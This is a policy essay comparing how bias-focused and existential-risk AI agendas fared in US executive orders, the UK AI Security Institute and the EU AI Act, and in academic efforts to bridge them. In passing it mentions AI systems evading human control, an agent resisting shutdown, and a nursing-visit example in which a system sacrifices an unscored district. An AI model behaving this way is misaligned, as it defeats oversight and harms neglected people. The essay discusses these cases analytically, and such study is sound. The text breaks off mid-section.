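Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assigned tasks to much of the federal government under eight principles. The first was safety, and the fourth was equity and civil rights. An executive order directs federal agencies in how to use their existing powers. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

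The civil-rights section relied mainly on guidance about existing law. The Attorney General had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices and a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing. The Labor Department had a year to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act, for example by using eviction records. The health department had to plan for the use of algorithms in welfare programmes, including ways to appeal to a human reviewer. Two financial regulators have some independence from the White House, so Biden only "encouraged" them to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias.

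The frontier-model section told the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly addresses the objection that compute thresholds miss small systems with dangerous uses in biology. The reporting rule did not let the government stop a release.

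The order targeted models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight". An official definition now included loss of control, which had long been a fringe subject among academics.

The order's definition of red-teaming covered both agendas. It described attacking a system to find its flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But until the government wrote guidelines for such tests, the order required developers to report only results about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so they could withhold findings about bias.

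The strongest protection against biased AI applied to the government's own systems. In March 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the White House budget office gave agencies until December to put safeguards, including checks for discrimination, on AI that affected people's rights, or stop using it.

Civil-rights organisations and AI safety groups both welcomed the order. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, called it an "AI Red Tape Wishlist".

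### Revocation and what came back

In their July 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on the technology. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order that required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025).

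The civil-rights tasks and the reporting duty lost their basis on the same day. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced during the Bletchley summit, kept its basis because it tested new models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the centre's job as evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

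The statement mentioned neither discrimination nor AI that evades human control. "Demonstrable" is also an awkward standard for the existential-risk community, which wants governments to act before anyone can demonstrate the worst danger. Still, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought bipartisan support had kept the institute's core mission going, as MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

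The civil-rights provisions had no equivalent institute. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its rules for agencies' own use of AI. The new rules still required testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" systems, which was more than many critics had expected, but they dropped the specific duty to look for discrimination. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

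On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that brought back some of the frontier programme in voluntary form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Under the order, the government asks companies for 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure firms, get access. A classified test of the model's hacking ability determines whether this process applies. The Research Service sees a shift from safety, such as building human values into AI, towards security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

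Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the June measures as a turn away from letting companies do as they liked. The turn was limited, since companies could decline to take part. The White House also kept the testing framework secret after finishing it in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as pressing ahead while the companies policed themselves.

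The testing centre was also in trouble. A House committee had voted in June to give it a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But by November it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outside researchers from either community can't check the work of a centre that tests models in secret, though it may still warn the president about a dangerous one.

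### Bletchley and the civil-society letter

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier models. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control. The fourth covered the full range of AI's possible effects on society, including bias and election interference.

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order, more than 100 organisations wrote to Sunak to protest about the AI summit. The data-rights group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) listed human-rights organisations, trade-union bodies and academics among the signatories. UNI Global Union, an international federation, quoted a passage in which the signatories called the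 summit a "closed-door event" that gave too much time to speculation about distant dangers from frontier AI. They added that the companies building these systems were the ones trying to shape the rules.

The letter's signatories thought that harms "in the here and now" deserved more of the summit's time, which someone who takes extinction seriously might dispute. They also thought that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and had been selective about which civil-society groups to involve. This second criticism doesn't depend on any view about extinction, and the existential-risk community had reason to share it, since a summit full of company executives is a poor place to agree on limits for companies. Amnesty International UK joined the protest and asked for commitments centred on human rights and the people affected, instead of "alarmist narratives".

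The non-binding declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley mentioned fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, and also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The summit's more practical results nearly all concerned frontier AI: an understanding that governments would test some models before release, an international scientific report led by Bengio, and the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an existing government taskforce.

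Sunak gave the new institute a remit to study risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks", according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

### From "safety" to "security"

The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". It would study how criminals and hostile groups might use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

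Kyle presented these as the priorities the institute had always had. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the remit, though it may fairly describe how most of the staff spent their time. Campaigners against bias and researchers worried about extinction could each see their own concern in the old name, as with the phrase "margin of safety" in Sunstein's account of regulatory agencies, but the word "security" covered bias less clearly.

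In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and work on AI assurance, or methods for checking whether a system deserves trust. This division of labour is reasonable in principle, since weapons tests and bias tests need different experts. But the challenge opened in 2023 with about £400,000 of public money, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million.

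Present-harm groups objected at once. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned". The fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN (2025) that the change was disappointing and accused the government of downgrading its ethical standards.

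The existential-risk community kept more of what it wanted in Britain than in America. Kyle's statement and letter cited Bengio's report to warn that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute therefore kept loss of control in its remit, although it no longer dealt with bias.

### Two sets of rules in one European law

The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI, such as hiring, and for models, including frontier models. The European Commission's original 2021 draft concentrated on uses, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct for companies, but the European Parliament insisted on binding rules. It passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

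The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are its main protection against present harms. They apply to AI in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public authorities, and some private firms such as banks that assess credit, must consider the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The Act also bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet.

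The model rules single out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

The Act defines systemic risks as large-scale dangers specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. They can include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The introductory text gives examples that cover both communities' concerns, without ranking them: weapons, hacking, self-replication and problems of human control, as well as discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy.

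### The ranking in the code of practice

The drafters of a code of practice had to decide what a developer should test first. Following the code is a recognised way for companies to show that they meet the Act's duties, though they may choose another. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the work. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society groups took part.

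The first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the same list of systemic risks as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved discrimination to a second list of risks for "potential consideration", together with other threats to fundamental rights.

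Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that making these assessments voluntary was "dangerous, undemocratic". They argued that a code could not change a law in which legislators had included fundamental rights. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that spring because it thought the code neglected the right to reliable information.

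The final code, published in July 2025, partly reversed that change. Every signatory must treat the same four risks as systemic. Signatories must also look for risks to fundamental rights, but each uses its own analysis to decide whether any of these is systemic for its model. A developer can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it isn't systemic, and go on to test for weapons risks. The code covers misinformation more firmly than discrimination, because harmful manipulation, one of the four risks, includes attempts to mislead large numbers of people.

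The narrower list is defensible. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, and even a small hiring program can discriminate. European equality law and the high-risk rules already deal with discrimination where it happens, but no rule about uses would stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen.

The critics replied, with good reason, that if thousands of employers build their hiring tools on the same general-purpose model, its biases affect all of those tools, but each employer sees only a small part of the pattern. A regulator who wanted to find the pattern would have to examine the model.

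OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of four risks.

### Which European rules apply now

The defence of the narrower list became weaker when the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was that companies should have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. The law firm Cooley gives 27 July 2026 as the day the changes took effect, less than a week before the duties for hiring tools and similar systems would have started. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates for high-risk systems:

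| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged for the original bans |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's full powers of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

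In December 2026, developers of frontier models have to assess whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and the AI Office can enforce that duty. Vendors of hiring programs don't yet have to meet the Act's requirements on biased training data, though equality law still applies to employers who use the programs. ComplexDiscovery notes that legislators kept the AI Office's enforcement date but postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

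The omnibus had some benefits for people worried about present harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it added new prohibited categories of AI and gave companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The second change eases the conflict between privacy law and bias audits.

The official reason for the delay is plausible. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of firms in many industries, and technical committees were late with the standards. The systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of developers, and a small group of experts wrote the code of practice for them in about ten months. But the delay also suited companies that disliked the rules, and the 16-month postponement gives them time to ask for another.

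### Shared instruments, legal form and elections

Combining the two agendas can let one concern benefit from the other's support. In the EU, it was the existential-risk community that benefited. The Commission had drafted a law about discrimination, safety and fundamental rights, and lawmakers added duties on frontier models late in the process. Those duties might have been much harder to pass as a separate bill in 2023, when three of the largest member states opposed them.

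A shared programme can make one concern easier to discard, but separate instruments did not protect discrimination policy from an administration that opposed it. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the civil-rights provisions disappeared while some of the model testing survived. The same document also revoked Biden's February 2023 order, which dealt with racial equity alone. Colorado's law covered only algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department went to court against it.

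Combining the two may have done more damage to the frontier-model rules. The complaint about "Radical Leftwing Ideas" applies much more to a section on equity than to a duty to report weapons tests, but the repeal removed both. It is doubtful that the reporting duty would have survived by itself, since Republicans also complained that the order hindered innovation.

The 2024 election therefore best explains why Trump revoked Biden's order. It is a poorer explanation for what followed, because 16 months later he asked companies for advance access to their models. By then the models were much better at hacking, and the security agencies had their own reasons to examine them. Work to prevent discrimination had no comparable supporters in the administration.

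Simple party differences explain even less in Britain. A Conservative prime minister included bias in the institute's remit, and a minister from Labour, the party behind most of Britain's equality laws, removed it. American politics may have had some influence. On 11 February 2025 the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle announced the new name three days later. The timing suggests a connection, but Kyle's explanation was that the name matched what the public expected of such a body.

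Covering both kinds of harm in one institute probably made bias easier to drop. Bias had been a small part of the institute's work, so Kyle could remove it from the remit while insisting that the work would not change. Closing a well-funded institute devoted to discrimination would have been more conspicuous, but nobody had offered to create one.

AI help with weapons and cyberattacks is the only concern that remained firmly established in all three programmes. It is not fully a present-harm or an existential-risk concern, and defence and intelligence officials support work on it. Loss of control remained in the British programme and the European code, but the American centre omitted it from its 2025 list. The existential-risk community would be unwise to regard the move towards security as a victory, since a government can care a great deal about hackers without caring much whether anyone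 can switch an AI system off.

Whether protections were written into law mattered more than whether a programme covered both kinds of harm. European politics moved to the right in 2024, and the new Commission put competitiveness ahead of new regulation, but it could not remove the AI Act's high-risk rules without the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. The rules were postponed instead. The present-harm community lost more in the code of practice, where experts chose the priorities and no parliament voted on the text. If the Act had named discrimination among the risks that every developer of a frontier model must test for, the drafters could not have moved it to an optional list.

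## Attempts at a common diagnosis, 2022–2026

Officials could drop discrimination from a list of AI risks partly because nobody had agreed on how it was connected to the others. Between 2022 and 2026, several writers tried to establish a connection. They wanted the two communities to share a diagnosis as well as demands, which is more ambitious than an incompletely theorized agreement. With a shared diagnosis, supporters of an audit law might have a common way to decide which tests to cut when money runs short.

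### The power of the companies

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described the two communities as fighting "a shared battle". It argued that all of AI's harms come from a few companies' power to make decisions that affect everyone, without anyone's consent. An AI system can do harm only if somebody builds it and gives it something to control, and people can refuse to do either.

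The essay described two possible worlds. In one, language models are "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them, and the pursuit of AGI is a cover for the damage they do. In the other, the companies are close to building superintelligence and are risking everyone's lives. The same companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, are responsible in both worlds, so people who want to restrain them don't need to know which world they live in.

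This goes deeper than the argument that AI harms share causes such as haste and uncompensated damage. On the power account, a company can rush a release and leave others to bear the damage because nobody is strong enough to stop it. The essay therefore proposed a broad political coalition that would use competition law, copyright suits, liability and limits on computing power, and would restrict research as well as products. Its writer worked on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and thought that small, poorly funded coalitions had delayed that technology for at least a decade.

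A commenter on the forum found a gap in the argument. If superintelligence poses no serious danger of extinction, the remaining harms might not justify opposing the companies altogether, because most useful industries do some damage. Wind farms, for instance, harm wildlife but may still be good overall. The commenter accepted that both communities have reason to oppose the companies if the danger is serious.

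Even then, the size of the danger affects how much people should give up to avoid it. A one-in-ten chance of extinction could justify halting research that might have produced new medicines, whereas a biased hiring tool justifies repairing or banning the tool.

The essay's writer replied that it was meant for people who already thought the present course too dangerous, for whatever reason. That is a fair answer, but it makes the shared diagnosis a condition for joining the coalition, so the diagnosis cannot persuade anyone who thinks the companies do more good than harm. People who join may still disagree about whether to demand a halt to research or compensation for its victims.

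The power account is also better at explaining who can impose a risk than what goes wrong. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that a system perfectly obedient to a dictator or a profit-seeking company could be terrible for everyone else. Making AI systems obedient would therefore leave the political problem unsolved. But for the reasons MIRI gives, even a public laboratory answerable to every citizen could train a system that it can't switch off.

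Terrorist misuse fits the account worst, since it becomes easier as more people get access to powerful models. The essay sensibly warned against enthusiasts who want to publish every capability, but that warning is hard to derive from the claim that concentrated power is the root of the problem.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Another approach connects the harms to each other. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh observed that most writers on existential risk imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She proposed a second possibility, an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár later studied how the two communities engage with each other.

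A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to almost everything, and each resource it acquired would help it acquire more. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage part of society, such as its markets or elections. The damage spreads where those parts depend on each other, and society gradually loses its ability to correct mistakes. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together do great damage. If the comparison holds, the two AI communities have something like the common cause that makes cooperation easier for climate scientists.

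Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040 and requires no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't coordinate a response because few people trust what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

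Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. Accumulative risks instead call for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a general crisis. A government could adopt both approaches.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that ordinary rules might miss the problem because repeated use of AI can do harm without any single event that clearly breaks a requirement. It treats accumulative risk as a separate kind of harm that deserves attention alongside existential risk. This position is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's claim that accumulative risk can become existential, but it does less to unite the communities.

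Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere, although the world's recovery also supports the objection.

Jedlička (2026) raises a more serious objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that in Kasirzadeh's account feedback only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, he argues, people notice that something is going wrong, form movements and change the law. He makes the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a related scenario in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work, culture and the running of the state.

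In Kasirzadeh's paper, citizens' resistance to surveillance leads governments to increase it. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, but she admits that nobody yet knows how to tell when a society is approaching the point where it can no longer correct itself. She hopes computer simulations will help. Until someone builds them, the accumulative hypothesis is a plausible account of how harms might combine, with no estimate of how likely that is. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, since he expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke major social conflict.

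### From misinformation to a failed crisis response

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already suggested, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), that existing AI might increase existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe. They use "risk factor" to mean something that makes a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. They describe how misinformation could weaken political institutions and public trust, which would then undermine the response to a pandemic. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires that the failed response lead to permanent collapse.

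| Link | Evidence offered | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run feeds spread misinformation | Documented cases. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users and prepare them for disinformation | How much would have spread without AI |
| Misinformation weakens trust and institutions | Suggestive. Polarisation helps misinformation spread, and it can make politicians less willing to compromise | How much of the distrust has other causes |
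| Distrust spoils the response to a crisis | Suggestive. Anti-vaccination conspiracy theories circulated throughout the COVID-19 pandemic | How much better the response would have been without them |
| A failed response leads to permanent collapse | None, only scenarios | Whether this can happen at all |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue from cases and do not measure the size of any effect. They note that many successful disinformation campaigns have used "cheap fakes", crude forgeries that need no advanced technology, so even the best-supported link is less about AI than it seems.

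A long chain is also less likely than any of its links. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the first three links has a 50% chance of holding, given the one before it, and the last has a 1% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00125

That is 1 in 800. But the accumulative hypothesis involves many chains. If there were twenty, all independent and equally likely, the chance that at least one led to collapse would be:

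1 − (1 − 0.00125)²⁰ ≈ 0.025

This is about 1 in 40, which most people would consider alarming. Chains in a real society would not be independent. The figure could be much higher if one failure makes the next more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects, or much lower if a failure alerts people who then repair the damage, as Jedlička expects.

The two communities can cooperate against misinformation without resolving this. A badly handled epidemic kills people even if civilisation survives, so the first three links, if they hold, are reason enough to act.

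Discrimination is a harder case. Kasirzadeh includes it among the violations of rights that weaken society, but she accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. An unjust society can be very stable. If a hiring tool rejects women for decades without causing unrest, it adds little to the danger of collapse, but each rejected woman has still been denied a job. A present-harm researcher could reasonably refuse a diagnosis that makes her case against discrimination depend on whether civilisation is at risk.

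### Safety in a social setting

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a different proposal in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar summarises it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as a call to study AI's risks within the wider social systems that AI is part of. On this view, an unsafe system can consist of a faulty model, a company that ignores warnings and a regulator without the staff to notice, so nobody needs to decide whether the "real" fault is technical or social.

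Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineering has long used sociotechnical methods. Inspecting the space shuttle alone, for example, would not have revealed how much NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about its risk. Similarly, a technical test can show whether an AI agent resists shutdown, but someone must also find out whether the engineer on night duty is allowed to stop it when doing so would lose the company a contract.

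In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a workshop at Stanford that brought together researchers from both communities. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes an argument made there by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. He had worked with Simon Zhuang on a mathematical result from AI safety: if a system maximises a score that leaves out something its owner cares about, it will tend to sacrifice that thing. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the missing thing could be a group of people.

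Suppose an AI system divides 100 hours of nursing visits among four districts, which each start with 25 hours. Its designers score it on the health of only three districts, because the fourth keeps no records. The system can always improve its score by taking another hour from the fourth district, so it ends up giving the other three about 33 hours each and the fourth none. People in the fourth district miss the system's benefits and lose the visits they had before. A standard argument for fearing a misaligned superintelligence is therefore also an argument for including marginalised groups.

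Some of the audience doubted that the mathematics applies so neatly to real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If infections spread from the fourth district to the others, neglecting it would lower the score, so the system would keep some visits there. The result is still closer to a common diagnosis than most of the alternatives because it describes one mechanism that can produce both kinds of harm, though it doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

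Workshop participants also heard about an attempt to put inclusion into practice. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias. Participants worried that accepting only rules with broad support would favour majorities. The experiment addressed whose values a model should follow and provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would remain under control.

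Some present-harm critics distrust the word "safety". *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, published in Tech Policy Press that same month, discussed the suggestion that "AI safety" names a well-funded community rather than a concept, and that this community increasingly sets the terms of debate. If so, people who study discrimination would gain a place in the field by accepting someone else's name for their work.

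In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should adopt a broad definition of safety that covers every harm from AI, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts. Under this definition, researchers who study bias and privacy would belong in any political discussion of safety, and people would judge each project on its merits.

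Britain's experience suggests that adopting sociotechnical language does little to protect work on bias. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), which cites Lazar and Nelson, also quotes a January 2024 document in which the UK's AI Safety Institute called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand and govern advanced AI. Thirteen months later, the government dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work. Researchers who want to keep discrimination on the agenda need a budget or a legal duty in addition to a definition.

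### Judging a risk and the politics of risk

The dispute over the word "safety" is partly about the political effects of discussing a risk at all. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed separating those effects from how serious the risk is. A warning about extinction can be both correct and convenient for AI companies, but in 2023 people often treated a judgment about one as settling the other.

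Sætra and Danaher recommended judging the risks with a risk matrix, a business tool that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rated extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely high in likelihood and lower in impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In their example of a chemical company, one executive worries about spills and another about the long-term future of the business, and a competent board would plan for both.

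The matrix still leaves a lot to argue about. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is:

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

If the chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Experts' estimates differ by more than that, so the result depends heavily on whom the organisation asks. Discrimination also has no obvious place on a scale that counts deaths. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may reject weighing an injustice that is certain to affect a few people against a small danger to everyone. With the matrix, the two sides could at least see whether they disagree about the probability, the harm or the way to compare them.

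Sætra and Danaher expected some critics to refuse even this. Bender had said that people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru and Torres had linked their ideas to eugenics. For such critics, putting extinction on the matrix already concedes too much. Sætra and Danaher accepted that choosing which risks to assess can be a political act. As a fallback with these critics, they suggested the kind of limited deal that Stix and Maas had proposed, for example on audits or military AI, but they called the chance of one "perhaps slim".

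The two questions are also hard to separate because much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them, so anyone who judges an estimate must also judge the people who made it. Independent testing would make the questions easier to separate, which gives both communities a reason to want it before they agree on anything else.

### Opposed forecasts, shared measures

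In April 2025 two widely read publications gave nearly opposite accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

That July, a few people from both sides attended a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who had taken part, brought a larger group together to write down what they agreed on. In November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

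The statement has eleven points, some about forecasts and some about policy. Both sides wanted developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe. They wanted independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They thought governments needed more technical expertise, and that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agreed that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, although only the *AI 2027* side expected self-improving AI to lead to an explosion of capability.

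Both sides accepted that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they disagreed about what would keep advanced AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other forms of control could help manage the danger, while the *AI 2027* side expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. An earlier response from the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, had also rejected labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, had explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

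The two sides agreed partly because they had similar expectations for the near future. Both thought AI would probably not have all the abilities of the best human workers before 2029, and would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of that year. AI progress in 2026 has already exceeded the second prediction. People who expect superintelligence soon may now want much more than audits and disclosure, while those who expect slower change may not.

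The statement also brings together people with different forecasts more than it brings together the two communities. None of its eleven points concerns discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Narayanan and Kapoor have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, but their dispute with the *AI 2027* side is mainly about how fast the technology will change the world. A civil-rights lawyer's dispute with an existential-risk researcher is also about whose injuries should take priority. One agreed point is that the spread of AI through the economy is "generally good", which a trade union whose members are losing work to AI would probably refuse to sign.

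## Measurements of the gap between the communities, 2025–2026

The Georgetown workshop depended on a few people willing to spend two days with their opponents. In 2025 and 2026, two pairs of researchers tried to measure how common such contact is in academic work. One pair looked at who writes papers with whom, and the other at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a wide gap, although part of it comes from how they separated the two fields.

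### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2020 and 2025. They first searched for safety keywords, such as "loss of control", "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition" and "labor rights". In a test on 225 papers whose topics they already knew, the search found most of the relevant papers but also accepted about half of the irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the main topic of each of the 11,831 papers that passed the search as safety, ethics or neither, based on its title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers.

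They then built a network of the researchers with at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same community. This is a share of co-author links, not the share of researchers who work only within their own community. If the communities were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half of the links would join people from the same community.

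A second network linked papers that shared an author, and only 71.2% of its links were within one field. Papers are more connected across the fields than researchers are, because a researcher who writes one paper with safety colleagues and another with ethics colleagues links the two papers even if the colleagues never meet.

The method may account for some of the 83.1%. A researcher's label has to come from her papers, so two people who write a paper together are more likely to get the same label. They will then look like members of one community partly because they collaborated.

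Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely chains of co-authors connect researchers. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other. When they kept all the links but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers, the figure was 21.5%, so the communities are further apart than chance would explain.

But the ethics researchers were also far from one another. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were within five steps, compared with 23.6% within safety. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of someone in safety than of someone else in ethics. At seven steps, there was almost no difference between pairs across the two communities and pairs within one.

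### The people in the middle

According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The researchers found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and checked who was on it. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would quickly break down without them.

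They tested this by deleting the best-connected authors, up to 200 of them, and did the same in two randomised networks. One had the same links but shuffled labels. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom they linked to. The table gives the share of paths between the communities that ran through the top 5% of authors.

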